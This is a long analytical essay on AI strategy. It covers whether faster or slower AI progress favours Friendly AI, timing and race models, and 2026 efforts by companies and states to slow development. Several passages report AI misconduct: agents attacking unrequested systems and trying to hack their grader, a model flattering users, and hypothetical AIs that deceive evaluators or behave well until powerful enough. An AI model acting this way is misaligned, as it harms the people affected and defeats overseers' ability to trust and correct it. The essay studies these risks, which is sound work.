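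These replies show that 26% is the wrong figure, but the right one could be lower. If six statements are each 80% likely, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are connected. Some of these premises make others less likely. The easier it is to build a superintelligence, the less time anyone has to solve Friendliness first. The more likely an AI is to be unfriendly by default, the harder it probably is to build a Friendly one. Someone who becomes more confident in the second premise should usually become less confident in the fifth, as Yudkowsky did.

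## Whether faster or slower AI progress favours Friendly AI

If the first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone, a careful group succeeds only if it finishes a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. Finishing in 2090 would be soon enough if nobody had built an unfriendly AI by then, but finishing in 2035 would be too late if one had arrived in 2034. Doubling the speed of all AI research would not by itself change which comes first, because it would bring both dates closer.

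In his 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, transcribed by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky judged designs by whether they could be built in time. He allowed that people might one day build an AI that answers questions without having any goals, which sounds safer than an AI that acts. He thought people could build almost anything in two hundred years, but he guessed that this design would take fifty years longer than a Friendly AI. He expected something more dangerous to arrive before then, so he left the design out of his plans.

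### What a delay costs

Ignoring the date itself needs some defence, since a later Friendly AI means more years without its benefits. The usual defence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating the loss from delay. Our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. With technology that people have at least outlined, each star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each second of delay in settling those stars loses about 10^29 lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

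Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though any delay wastes some of the galaxies' resources. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources remain usable for one billion, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades, so almost any improvement in safety is worth the wait.

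The argument assumes that a life counts equally whenever it happens, and that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to cutting a happy life short. Many people reject the second assumption, and on their view the date Friendly AI arrives matters much more.

### Differential development and dual-use research

If only the order matters, the obvious strategy is to speed up work on Friendly AI and slow down other AI work. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) called this kind of strategy "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He thought that nobody could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that people could influence how quickly technologies arrived and perhaps in what order. For example, he wanted defences against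 nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had those weapons.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) credits Bostrom with the term but not the concept. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests the Mohists of ancient China as a very early forerunner. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

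Much AI research is dual-use, meaning that it helps people build both Friendly and unfriendly AI. In 2011 Wei Dai asked whether people interested in Friendly AI should avoid dual-use topics altogether. His examples of safe topics were metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works. He considered logical uncertainty dual-use. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and any powerful reasoner could use a good answer. He also considered decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, dual-use to a lesser extent. He doubted that researchers could keep dual-use results secret for long.

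Following this rule would leave out most of the work of building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that about 10% of that work lay in specifying how the AI should determine what to value, and 90% in building the rest of the AI rigorously enough for those values to survive self-improvement. In 2001 he had found a similar ratio reassuring, because it meant that Friendliness would add little to the work of building an AI. The ratio is a problem for differential development, because the 90% is also work on how to build an AI. Yudkowsky said he couldn't picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

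Research that seems useful mainly for Friendly AI can also speed up AI in general when somebody finds a new use for it. Companies used one such technique, learning from people's judgements what they want, to turn programs that continued a text into assistants that people would pay for, and the income helped fund more powerful models. The technique looks safe because an AI that doesn't care what people want has little need of it.

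Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, accepted that research on Friendliness might make unfriendly AI more likely within any given number of years, but he still favoured it because he thought it reduced the risk that nobody would ever build a Friendly AI. He put that risk at about 95% if people did the research early and 97% if they waited until they could copy human brains into computers. Wei Dai replied that if early success was so unlikely, the research mostly used up time needed for other routes, such as raising human intelligence first. Both of Nesov's figures are guesses, and a modest error about how much the research helps unfriendly AI could reverse the small difference between them.

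### A simple timing model

Suppose that somebody builds an unfriendly AI at a constant rate λ per year, and that making a Friendly one will take *T* years. The chance of finishing the Friendly AI first is then e^(−λ*T*). With λ at 2% and *T* at 30 years, this is e^(−0.6), or 55%.

| What happens | λ | *T* | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 30 years | 55% |
| Extra funding speeds up Friendliness only | 2% | 20 years | 67% |
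| The funded work also helps unfriendly AI | 3% | 20 years | 55% |
| A result helps Friendliness by 20% and unfriendly AI by 10% | 2.2% | 24 years | 59% |

The chance of success depends only on the product of λ and *T*, so work that cuts *T* by a third helps as long as it raises λ by less than half. In the last row, an innovation that speeds up Friendly AI twice as much as AI in general raises the chance of success by four percentage points. This contradicts one of Yudkowsky's readers, who thought such an innovation would probably still be a bad idea.

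The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because nobody could have built a superintelligence in 1950 and the danger grows as computers and methods improve. Suppose instead that λ is zero for twenty years and 6% a year after that. A project that takes thirty years still has a 55% chance of success, but one that takes twenty is now certain to succeed, so saving ten years adds 45 percentage points instead of 12. Early research and any delay in the start of the dangerous period are both more valuable in this version.

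The model also treats *T* as known, when it might be infinite. It counts a finished Friendly AI as a success, though the design could contain a mistake. It leaves out other disasters that might happen first, and it leaves out people's reactions. News that one group was close might make its rivals hurry or governments step in. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts, but they show how much a claim about speed depends on what else the same work speeds up.

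### The argument for slower growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (2013), Yudkowsky suspected that Friendly AI would have better odds if the economy grew at 1% a year than at 4%. He still thought that economic growth was one of the best things that could happen to people in any future without superintelligence.

He thought unfriendly AI research would probably be easier to divide among many people. He expected Friendly AI to need a series of deep insights, each building on the one before, so a thousand extra researchers couldn't start on the tenth until someone had the ninth. Unfriendly AI might be assembled from many separate pieces that different teams could build at the same time, and it would probably also benefit more from raw computing power. He therefore expected a richer world, with more researchers and computers, to speed up unfriendly AI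 more than Friendly AI. He wished the deadline were 2055 instead of 2035.

Adding a term to the timing model reproduces this result. Let *g* be the speed of AI research relative to today, and suppose unfriendly AI arrives at rate λ*g*. Friendly AI requires *S* years of work that can't be sped up and, at today's speed, *P* years of work that speeds up in proportion to *g*, so it takes *S* + *P*/*g* years. The exponent becomes λ(*gS* + *P*). If *S* is zero, *g* cancels out and growth makes no difference. One reader made this objection, saying that slowing the whole economy would only delay whichever AI was coming first. With *S* at 20 years, *P* at 10 years and λ at 2%, the chance of success is 55% at today's speed, 45% at 1.5 times that speed, and 67% at half speed.

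Everything therefore depends on *S*, and readers gave several reasons to think it was small or that growth affected it less than Yudkowsky supposed:

- Peer review and similar institutions already help many mathematicians work on what looks like a single line of thought.
- Chip research had all the money it could use, so its remaining limits might be the kind that money can't remove. Research on Friendliness had very little money, and more would have gone a long way.
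- Research is such a small part of the economy that overall growth hardly determines it. A cold war between the United States and China could slow growth while speeding up military technology.

Another reader thought the conclusion depended on so many separate claims that the chance of them all being true was less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that multiplying a long list of steps can make anything look impossible. His main claim was that Friendliness includes problems that are harder to divide among researchers than work on the many rough designs for unfriendly AI. He put the odds on this claim at between two and four to one, and admitted that it was the weak point. Wei Dai, who had also thought it obvious that slower growth helped, became less sure during the debate, and so did Yudkowsky.

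*Economic growth and parallelization of work* examines the same claim, that safety research depends more than AI research does on insights that build on one another. Events have supported Yudkowsky on computing power, since companies have made AI more capable largely by using far more of it. They have supported him less on safety research, because much of it now consists of experiments on existing models, which hundreds of people can run in parallel. He could reply that these experiments aren't the hard part, and that the theory he had in mind is still missing.

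He asked whether a good person should pass up chances to help economic growth. He had his own ideas for raising it, such as a national network of self-driving electric cars, and felt reluctant to publish them. He never suggested that anyone should try to damage the economy. He thought any such effort would have very little effect and that many ways of trying would be risky.

### Arguments for speed

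Waiting is safe only if nothing else goes badly wrong in the meantime. Bostrom argued in 2002, much as Yudkowsky had the year before, that an early superintelligence would help people deal with other dangers. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself sooner or later.

Suppose other catastrophes happen at a rate μ of 0.5% a year, and assume for the moment that all work on AI speeds up or slows down equally. The chance of success is 47% at today's speed. It falls to 41% at half speed, because the world is exposed to the other risks for sixty years instead of thirty, and rises to 51% at double speed. But some safety work can't be hurried, and a slowdown leaves more time for it. When the model includes both effects, a small slowdown from today's speed helps if λ*S* is greater than μ*P*. Here λ*S* is 0.4 and μ*P* is 0.05, so slower is better by a wide margin.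 The answer would be the opposite if nearly all safety work could speed up along with AI, or if a nuclear or biological catastrophe were much more likely than an unfriendly AI.

By 2014 Bostrom had become wary of faster computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, he thought that remaining in the present situation carried a low risk compared with moving to superintelligence. One participant, Kenzi Amodei, disagreed, citing the "Great Filter", the name for whatever explains why we see no sign of civilisations spreading across the galaxy. If the filter is a disaster that most civilisations meet at about our stage, waiting could be much more dangerous than it looks.

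Economists have offered another reason for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society goes through a dangerous period when it can build doomsday weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth increases the danger at first but ends the period sooner. In the discussion under *Existential risk and economic growth*, which concerns a model of this kind, a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people worried about AI were thinking of the next twenty to a hundred. Over the first century, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. The later benefit would come too late if somebody built a superintelligence during that century.

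If researchers slow down while chipmakers carry on, more spare hardware accumulates before somebody finds the right software, so a late discovery could lead to a sharper takeoff than an early one. One of Yudkowsky's readers wished that Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, so that people would have started thinking about Friendly AI when machines were still too weak to be dangerous. Another pointed out that computing was the main exception to the economic stagnation Yudkowsky was hoping for.

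This objection doesn't apply to slowing hardware and software together. It is also weaker while AI companies are short of chips, as they have been in recent years, because there is then less unused computing power to apply to a new discovery. But it counts against a slowdown that stops companies training new models but lets chip factories keep expanding.

The strongest pressure for speed comes from the interests of people alive now. Bostrom noted in 2003 that his case for patience changes for someone who cares about existing people but not about bringing more into being. Such a person has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom's 2026 paper calculates this trade-off. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%,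 they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching at once, with a chance *x* of killing everybody, then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only twenty years to a life, the limit would be about 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% risk of death for a small chance at a very long life, and Bostrom adds versions in which extra years count for less as they accumulate. More importantly, the launch can be delayed rather than abandoned. Under a rule he credits to a 2021 model by Binder, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety work raises the chance of a good launch, in proportion, by more than the yearly risk from everything else. If the launch has a 50% chance of going well and other catastrophes threaten humanity at 0.2% a year, another year must add more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone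 who counts only existing people, the main risk of waiting is ordinary death, at about 2.5% a year, so another year must add about 1.2 points, or twelve times as much.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by decades about when to launch. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct view overall, but thought it could be part of it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he found abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader in the online discussion expected people to quote the paper's surgery metaphor in support of acceleration and forget its assumptions. The paper's calculations also assume that somebody can choose the launch date for the whole world.

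### Whether safety can come later

All of these models depend on *T*, and *T* would be much shorter if people could build a powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards. Whether this is possible was the main technical disagreement at the meeting of 27 October 2013 among Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science and Amodei a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published the transcript and a summary that all five had approved.

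Muehlhauser compared building Friendly AI to writing autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about the system's behaviour choose a different structure from engineers who only want it to work. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which no one aiming for safety would design. Yudkowsky also wanted safety built in from the start.

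Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in AI development they can add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but it requires persuading the people who build AI to start again in a different way.

To test Yudkowsky's position, Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a hypothetical Google visual system that was as good as a human's but used statistical methods nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as the learning method was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was more nervous about parts that chose actions, and most nervous about parts that chose how the AI would modify itself. So he thought designers could reuse parts of an unsafe AI, but probably couldn't add Friendliness to a complete one.

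Yudkowsky distrusted testing because a superintelligence would face circumstances that no test had covered. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, and it passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that confused happiness with smiling would be too badly made to become that powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference, and only its programmers would be mistaken about its goal. An AI can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable happens when it has the wrong goal.

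Karnofsky objected that people should put off the hardest problems until they had better AI to help, and then study them in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky was underestimating the problem. Karnofsky said that Yudkowsky was the one underestimating it, and put the chance of solving it without such tools at basically zero. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that progress by then might be too fast to leave time for the work, and that an AI able to help might not itself be safe.

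Since then, companies have mostly followed Karnofsky's order. They first train a large neural network to predict text, and the result will continue a cruel or dangerous document as readily as a helpful one. They then train it further to act as an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and people or other AI systems rate the model's own answers, sometimes against a written list of principles. The training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Companies also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, such as programming. Some developers remove dangerous material from the data before the main training run, but most work on a model's behaviour comes after it.

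Yudkowsky's forecasts at the meeting compare poorly with this. He thought neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. When Steinhardt said that companies would have good reason to work on how an AI learns its goals, Yudkowsky asked who was doing so and predicted that still nobody would be in thirty years. This work became central to how companies make AI products in less than ten years.

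Steinhardt's view has also held up well on a more technical point. Yudkowsky held that an AI would not form categories such as "person" or "manipulation" merely by learning to predict the world. Steinhardt expected an AI to form them in order to predict people, but said that nothing would connect them to its actions. Models trained on human writing can discuss what counts as a person or as manipulation in terms that people recognise, and developers use later training to try to connect these categories to the models' actions.

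How well it does so is harder to tell. Yudkowsky warned that an AI which learned what humans approve of would also learn all the ways to fool them into approving. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users, and said it had relied too much on their short-term feedback. That case was mild and reversible, but Yudkowsky's main prediction concerned an AI too powerful for anyone to reverse its mistakes. The success of late training on weaker systems is weak evidence about such an AI. The trial-and-error training on tasks is also closer to what made him nervous than Amodei's visual system was, and AI now helps write its successors' code.

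Both sides in 2013 agreed that being able to look inside an AI and understand its goals could settle the matter, because people wouldn't have to rely on tests of its behaviour. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate, and Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, this would be why. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a neural network uses, but they can't yet identify its goals this way.

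If late safety work is effective, the best speed changes once AGI exists. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes moderately well before then, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and then more and more slowly as the easy problems run out. On those assumptions, it is often best to hurry towards AGI and then wait before using it fully, often for a few months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky's argument about serial research is a reason not to hurry, since work that takes decades of thought has to happen before the system exists. A developer can also wait a year at the end without being overtaken only if it is more than a year ahead, or if its rivals wait too.

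## How competition between projects reduces safety

A developer that wants time to make its AI safe has to worry about rivals that won't take the time. Joshua Fox's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) raised this worry about the Singularity Institute. Fox doubted, as Legg had in 2008, that the institute would finish first. It led in the theory of safe AI, because hardly anyone else was working on it, but he saw no reason to think it would lead in building anything. He expected that a team using whatever rough methods worked would finish first.

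A careful team is at a disadvantage because it can use only methods it has good reason to think are safe, while a careless team can use any method. With equal talent and money, the careless team should never be slower. Some of the institute's supporters thought its theory would also be the best guide to building an intelligent machine, which would make up for the restriction. Fox answered that any working system would still need shortcuts that the theory didn't cover. He wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures too, for the imperfect AIs that other people were likely to build.

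This argument takes each team's carefulness as given. A careful team may also become less careful when it sees a rival catching up.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

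A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back if

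*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing. This is Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5 and still win. If both teams start with complete safety, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. Winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.5. To win now, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which is worth less to it than the 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) it gets from letting the leader win, so the follower stops cutting and the chance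 of disaster is 50%.

At an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success and will take any risk to prevent it. The leader is secure only if the follower couldn't win even with no precautions. That limits the leader's safety to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

If the leader in the first example refused to cut its safety, the follower would win with a safety level of nearly 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30% instead of 50%. The leader cuts anyway, because it values a 50% chance of its own success at 0.5 and a 70% chance of its rival's success at only 0.28. Close races are the most dangerous. If the teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero.

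### More teams and less information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, because skipping precautions makes up for only a small part of the gap between teams.

Consider *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also costs it ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Similar calculations cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

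| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and the enmity between teams. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks whenever the top two are close, which happens more often.

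Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and summed this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They noted that keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build, although their result on information might seem to favour secrecy.

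### Races without a single winner

The model ends when one team builds the first AI, but the case for expecting one project to settle the outcome is weaker than it looked in 2008. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that a rival falling behind can steal the leader's AI model, or sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They thought no major AI company could soon prevent a determined state from stealing its model. An AI one step ahead of its rivals might not be enough to dominate them, even if one fifteen steps ahead would be.

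In some models, several teams can profit. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market over many rounds in proportion to their speed. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it gets 60% of the market and its careful rival gets 40%. Teams that skip safety also risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. In *To regulate or not* (2019), this risk falls only on the team that took it, which gives even a selfish team a good reason to be careful. That assumption doesn't fit an unfriendly superintelligence, which would harm careful and careless teams alike.

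*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn continuing profits and choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they develop at full speed together, and that safety research moves half as fast. If they keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by only 5% a year. But if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year, both firms would earn more by keeping pace than by racing forever.

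Each firm might still race if it expected the other to. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome in the simple strategies that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the public would find restraint easier.

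Knowing about a rival's capabilities supports restraint here, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to maintain. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that can watch and respond to each other have a reason to hold back for as long as the other does. AI companies now respond to one another's releases all the time, so openness about capabilities probably helps more than the 2013 result suggests.

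### Whether safety always costs speed

Some safety work makes a product better. Customers want an AI that follows instructions, and the training that turned text predictors into assistants made them both better behaved and easier to sell. Suppose that in the 2013 model, raising safety from 0 to 0.4 doesn't slow a team down. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of 0.7 without risk of being overtaken, since the follower gains no speed by going below 0.4. The chance of disaster falls to 30%, whether enmity is 0.6 or 1.

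Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped to extend this effect by getting companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes some of the same pressure in China, where the AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. But customers reward the kinds of safety they can see, and an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving would look safe to them.

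Amodei no longer thinks that competing on safety is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to slow down. One reason was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

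There is also evidence that companies give up safety when it competes with products. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking precedence over safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke its promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on superintelligence.

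Racing can also make safety research less effective even if nobody cuts its budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous abilities or bad goals, which is of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when it finds a problem.

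### Whether companies can agree to slow down

The 2013 model rules out binding agreements between teams, though the paper suggests them as a way to escape the race. By 2026 many people in the industry wanted such an agreement. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced.

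Amodei proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

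But agreement between competitors may be illegal. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on behalf of other customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accepted that each company could slow down on its own, but argued that rivals who agree to slow down together give customers less for their money. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented a continuing debate over whether such an agreement needs special protection under competition law. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate these talks or at least allow them.

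The agreements so far are mostly voluntary. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a White House accord of 29 September in which six American companies made voluntary safety commitments. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) was still discussing a legal speed limit on self-improving AI as one of Amodei's proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The company heads have shown that rivals can agree on a direction, but not yet that any of them will give up a lead because of it.

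### The case against racing between states

States have no court that can punish them for racing, or for agreeing not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is nevertheless against a state's own interests. They begin with the usual case for racing, written as a prisoner's dilemma, and revise the payoffs as they go. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice, and only their order is meant seriously:

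| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes a race worse, but racing is still each state's better choice whatever its rival does. The revision is based on five dangers: AI that takes over, people who use obedient AI to seize power, a preventive war, a series of shocks that brings down institutions, and a gradual handover of control to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of AI takeover. The others require laws and treaties as well as technology, which take more time than a race allows. AI could also make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping one state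 locate another's missile submarines.

The payoffs in the last row turn the prisoner's dilemma into a "stag hunt", in which each state does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Taking the numbers literally, holding back is better than racing if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. In the row before, holding back is never better than racing, and equally good only if the rival is certain to hold back. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, which are also the hardest to secure.

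One objection is that the rival may race anyway, in which case most of the danger would exist whatever a state did, and by racing it could at least avoid defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to join in. They take no position on the case where a rival is certain to race. In 2025 they thought that no race between states was yet under way and found little evidence that China was pursuing one. The situation has since become less clear. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese companies, while starting to take AGI seriously, take superintelligence much less seriously.

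Fear of a catastrophe could make restraint more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm of a catastrophe at *C*. If a state were sure to overtake a paused rival by racing, and would get nothing if the rival won, racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing would be worth 0. Racing is then the better choice unless the state thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser would still get 0.3, because some of the winner's benefits spread, the threshold falls to about 3.7.

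In the 2013 model, making the catastrophe worse has the same effect as lowering the enmity. If losing is worse than winning by *W*, the enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), where a larger *C* means a worse catastrophe. A greater fear of catastrophe may therefore not make projects more careful, because a greater fear of losing can cancel it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that states which see coming second as infinitely bad will dismantle their safeguards to go faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

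Roussel and colleagues find that states that are nearly level tend to race, as in the earlier model. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it, so a pause by the leader alone can fail even if the leader has good reasons for it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more likely to hold, because neither side can count on winning.

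For states that don't trust each other, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements with inspections and penalties. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, though advanced AI may eventually not need them as methods become more efficient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could only threaten missile strikes. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's record of the meeting.

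### The argument against staying out

If a careful project refuses to race, careless ones will build AI without it. Amodei defends building AI on similar grounds, arguing that staying out would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

In the 2013 model, the argument is right for some teams and wrong for others. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.6, an enmity of 0.6, and full knowledge of one another. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader withdraws, the new leader is ahead by only 0.1, and the chance rises to 83%. If the middle team withdraws instead, the leader's margin grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 33%. If the weakest team withdraws, the chance stays at 50%. A new project therefore makes the race safer only if it will lead by more than the present leader does, and makes it more dangerous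 if it arrives close behind the leader.

Those teams are all equally eager to avoid disaster, and any of them would take full precautions if it had no competitors. People who argue for joining the race usually think that their rivals are careless for reasons other than competition, such as not believing in the danger. If so, a careful team can do good by winning, even with a narrow lead. But it also needs that lead in order to stay careful, and Fox had argued that a careful team was unlikely to have one.

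A careful company may also influence the others without winning. In one small example, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did. A group with no advanced AI of its own probably couldn't have set that example. But each capable newcomer gives the existing companies another rival to fear, and one that starts near the front also narrows the lead that would let one of them slow down.

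## Secret or open research

A project's lead depends partly on what its rivals can learn from it. The project can withhold results that make AI more capable, results that make AI safer, or facts about itself, such as its goals and progress. A company can publish its safety research while guarding its models and saying little about its plans, though people often argue about openness as if it were a single choice.

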